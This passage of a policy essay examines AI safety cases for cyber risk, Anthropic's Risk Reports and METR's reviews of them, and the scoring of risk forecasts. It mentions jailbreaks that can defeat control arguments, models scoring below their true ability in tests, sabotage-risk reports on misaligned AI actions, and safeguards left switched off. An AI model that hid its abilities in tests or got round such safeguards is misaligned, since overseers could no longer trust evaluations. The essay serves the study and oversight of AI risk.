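| The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Separate arguments about familiar and novel kinds of attack | How much risk is acceptable |
| It poses no unacceptable risk through familiar attacks | A list of scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target | Whether the list omits an easier route to harm |
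| It can't make a technical non-expert as good as a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure | Two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them | Whether success on puzzles predicts success against real infrastructure |
| It scored below the apprentice's level | Test results and an independent review of them | What score represents an apprentice |
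| The testers drew out its full ability | Records of the prompts, tools and further training they tried | When they had tried hard enough |

Goemans and colleagues advise developers to start with the easiest scenarios. If a model can't help a beginner with a simple attack, it is unlikely to be dangerous in a harder scenario.

Whether a model passes can depend on the developer's judgement about which apprentices to test. Suppose non-experts solve 10% of the challenges on their own and apprentices solve 40%. A model that helps non-experts solve 35% would pass, even though it more than triples their success rate. If the developer had tested slightly weaker apprentices who solved 30%, the same model would fail.

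Nobody can list all the novel attacks in advance, so the part of the safety case that covers them relies on what the developer will do after release. The developer has to monitor for new kinds of attack, revise the safety case when one appears, and be able to take the model offline quickly. This can't work for models with downloadable weights, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

The template also records "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. For example, a developer under commercial pressure might choose tasks its model does badly on, or a state might have a private collection of software flaws and use it to train the model further than the testers could. Goemans and colleagues suggest outside checks on the choice of tasks and more cautious thresholds, but they assume some claims without evidence, including that the testers have considered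 every important reason why a model might score below its true ability.

The main advantage of a safety case over an ordinary model report is that critics can challenge specific claims. They can ask for the evidence behind the claim about apprentices, for example, instead of disputing a general statement that the company weighed everything and found the risk low. But a clear layout can also make a weak argument look stronger than it is, especially to readers who assume that every box in a diagram is equally well supported.

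The 2024 template no longer fits the strongest cyber models. A company can't argue that Astra is unable to help a novice when its default safeguards are what stop it from writing exploits on request. The company needs what Goemans and colleagues call a control argument, which holds that the model can't cause the harm with its safeguards in place. The evidence would come from attempts to break those safeguards, which testers would have to keep repeating because a newly discovered jailbreak can invalidate the case. Inability arguments remain useful for the highest biological thresholds, which Anthropic and OpenAI say their models have not reached.

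Goemans and colleagues wrote the template for decisions about release, but noted that developers also need assurance before training a model. The breach at Hugging Face showed why, because it happened during testing. A safety case in the older engineering tradition would already have covered testing.

### Risk reports and their reviewers

Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to a regularly published safety argument. Since February 2026, the company's policy has required one every three to six months. Each report must describe the threats, the evidence about the models, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic based the format partly on a May 2025 report on its safeguards, which it had found useful for its own understanding.

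In a full external review, the reviewer receives a version of the report with almost nothing removed and has 30 days to comment publicly. The reviewer must assess whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, state any disagreement with its main claims, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. The reviewer must also say whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable and whether they hide anything relevant to a disagreement. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewer.

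Before adopting the process, Anthropic tried it in a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would cause a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions (Anthropic, 2025). METR and an internal Anthropic team responsible for challenging such assessments reviewed the report, with access to the redacted passages. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examined a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

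METR was much more critical two months later. Anthropic's February Risk Report had concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion and that the case for it rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the survey and the coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one person's missing answer as a "no", in a survey where each answer was worth about six percentage points.

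METR also identified a gap in the argument. Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research, but AI could add to the same danger by greatly speeding up research before that point.

Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. By May, METR had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. If METR had relied only on Anthropic's original evidence, it would probably have disagreed, so an announcement that "METR agrees the risk is very low" would have been accurate but badly misleading. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote a second version of its review to cover the changes.

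These reviews concern AI automating research or acting against its developer, so they do not directly check judgements about cyber or biological risk, but they show that a reviewer can find errors the company's own process missed. A similar review of the judgement on Mythos 5 might have examined the exercise with six teams of biologists, where the small sample raises much the same question as the staff survey.

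A reviewer who only reads the company's argument can miss facts that the company left out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, according to the August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic did not run its biological weapons classifiers on chats with contractors for 11 months, until April 2026. This was still the case when Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February. A reviewer could have found the problem by comparing the list of safeguards with records of where they were running, but not by checking the logic of the written argument.

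The disclosure is also an argument for regular reports, which give a company a fixed occasion to admit such failures. The Trust had not used its power to request an external review of the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report, thezvi recommends that the Trust request one next time.

### Probabilities and recorded dissent

A verdict of "not crossed" can mean that everyone at the company was confident, or that a narrow majority was. Goemans and colleagues suggest giving each claim in a safety case a probability. If a case depends on eight independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all eight are true is about 66%. If any of them is false, the argument fails, although the model might still be safe.

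A company could also publish each assessor's probability that a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose five of seven assessors say 5% and the other two say 50%. The median is 5%, but the average is about 18%. If the company had decided to add safeguards at 10%, whether it added them would depend on which figure it used. Readers should know that two assessors said 50% and what evidence led them to that estimate.

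Published numbers would also make it easier to see whether a company was consistent. If it added safeguards to one model at 15% and released a similar one without them at 25%, it would have to explain the difference.

Forecasts become more useful when someone scores them. A common method, the Brier score, counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then squares the difference between that number and the forecast probability. Lower scores are better. For example, three assessors might each forecast the probability that an outside tester will find a serious jailbreak within 90 days of a model's release.

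| Forecast | Score if someone finds one | Score if nobody does | Average score if the true chance is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

The assessor who said 30% does best on average, but could easily do worse than one of the others on any single question. The differences are so small that it would take many forecasts to tell skill from luck.

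The most serious harms are too rare for forecasts of them to be scored this way. Companies would have to score forecasts of nearer events, such as the result of the next laboratory trial or the date when a model first completes a harder cyber range. Someone who predicts those well may still be poor at judging what terrorists would do. Also, if a forecast of serious misuse leads a company to restrict a model, the forecast may look wrong only because the restriction prevented the misuse. Assessors can partly avoid this problem by forecasting what the model could do in a test without its safeguards.

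Anthropic's policy already requires it to send internal criticism of a Risk Report to the board and the Trust along with the report. But it promises the public only the report, and staff may write more frankly when competitors and journalists won't read their comments. Publishing staff's probability estimates anonymously, with short reasons, could preserve some of that frankness, though colleagues in a small team may guess who wrote what. Lawyers may also object to a document in which staff estimate, say, a 20% chance that their product could help make a weapon.

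### What the proposals cost

Openness can help attackers, who can learn from a full account of elicitation how to get more dangerous work out of a model. A realistic test question may also describe part of a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues would let companies withhold such details if they show them to an independent body, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them. Readers would have to trust that body, but this is better than having to trust the company alone. Companies can also publish a question with the pathogen's name removed, as OpenAI has done.

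A test kept fixed for consistency can stop measuring what matters. Anthropic's current policy calls for a strong argument instead of particular test results, because the company doubts it can specify the right tests far in advance. It acknowledges that developers may then have very different ideas of what counts as a good argument. A partial solution is to run the old and new tests side by side for a model or two. If OpenAI had reported scores for o1 and o3 on both formats of the virology test, readers could have seen that the easier format had stopped showing progress.

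The speed of development is harder to deal with. A Risk Report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next one may not appear for six months, so a reader could be relying on information that is seven months old. METR's review of the February report came out in May and did not cover the newer Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the external review requirement applies to Risk Reports and not to these analyses.

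Safety cases could help here if developers kept them up to date, as engineers do in other industries. A reviewer could examine the whole argument once, then check only the claims that a new model affects. If the new model has the same filters but better cyber skills, the reviewer would concentrate on whether the filters still hold against a more capable user. This would save time, though a reviewer might miss an old assumption that was no longer true.

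Several of the proposals support one another. A warning level fixed in advance also serves as the kind of falsification condition that STREAM calls for, and a STREAM report contains much of the evidence that a safety case needs. External reviewers can check both the report and the safety case. If several companies adopted the same warning levels, those levels would serve as common minimum thresholds.

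Fixed triggers and holistic arguments are harder to reconcile, because a company that can answer every warning with a persuasive safety case may never have to act on the warnings. One solution could be for the company to add safeguards when a warning goes off, then use a safety case to persuade an outside reviewer that it can remove them.

Published probabilities create a similar problem if they have automatic consequences. A company that must act at 10% has a reason to report 9%. Outside assessors could estimate the probabilities instead, but they would need to see the evidence early enough to do so before the release.
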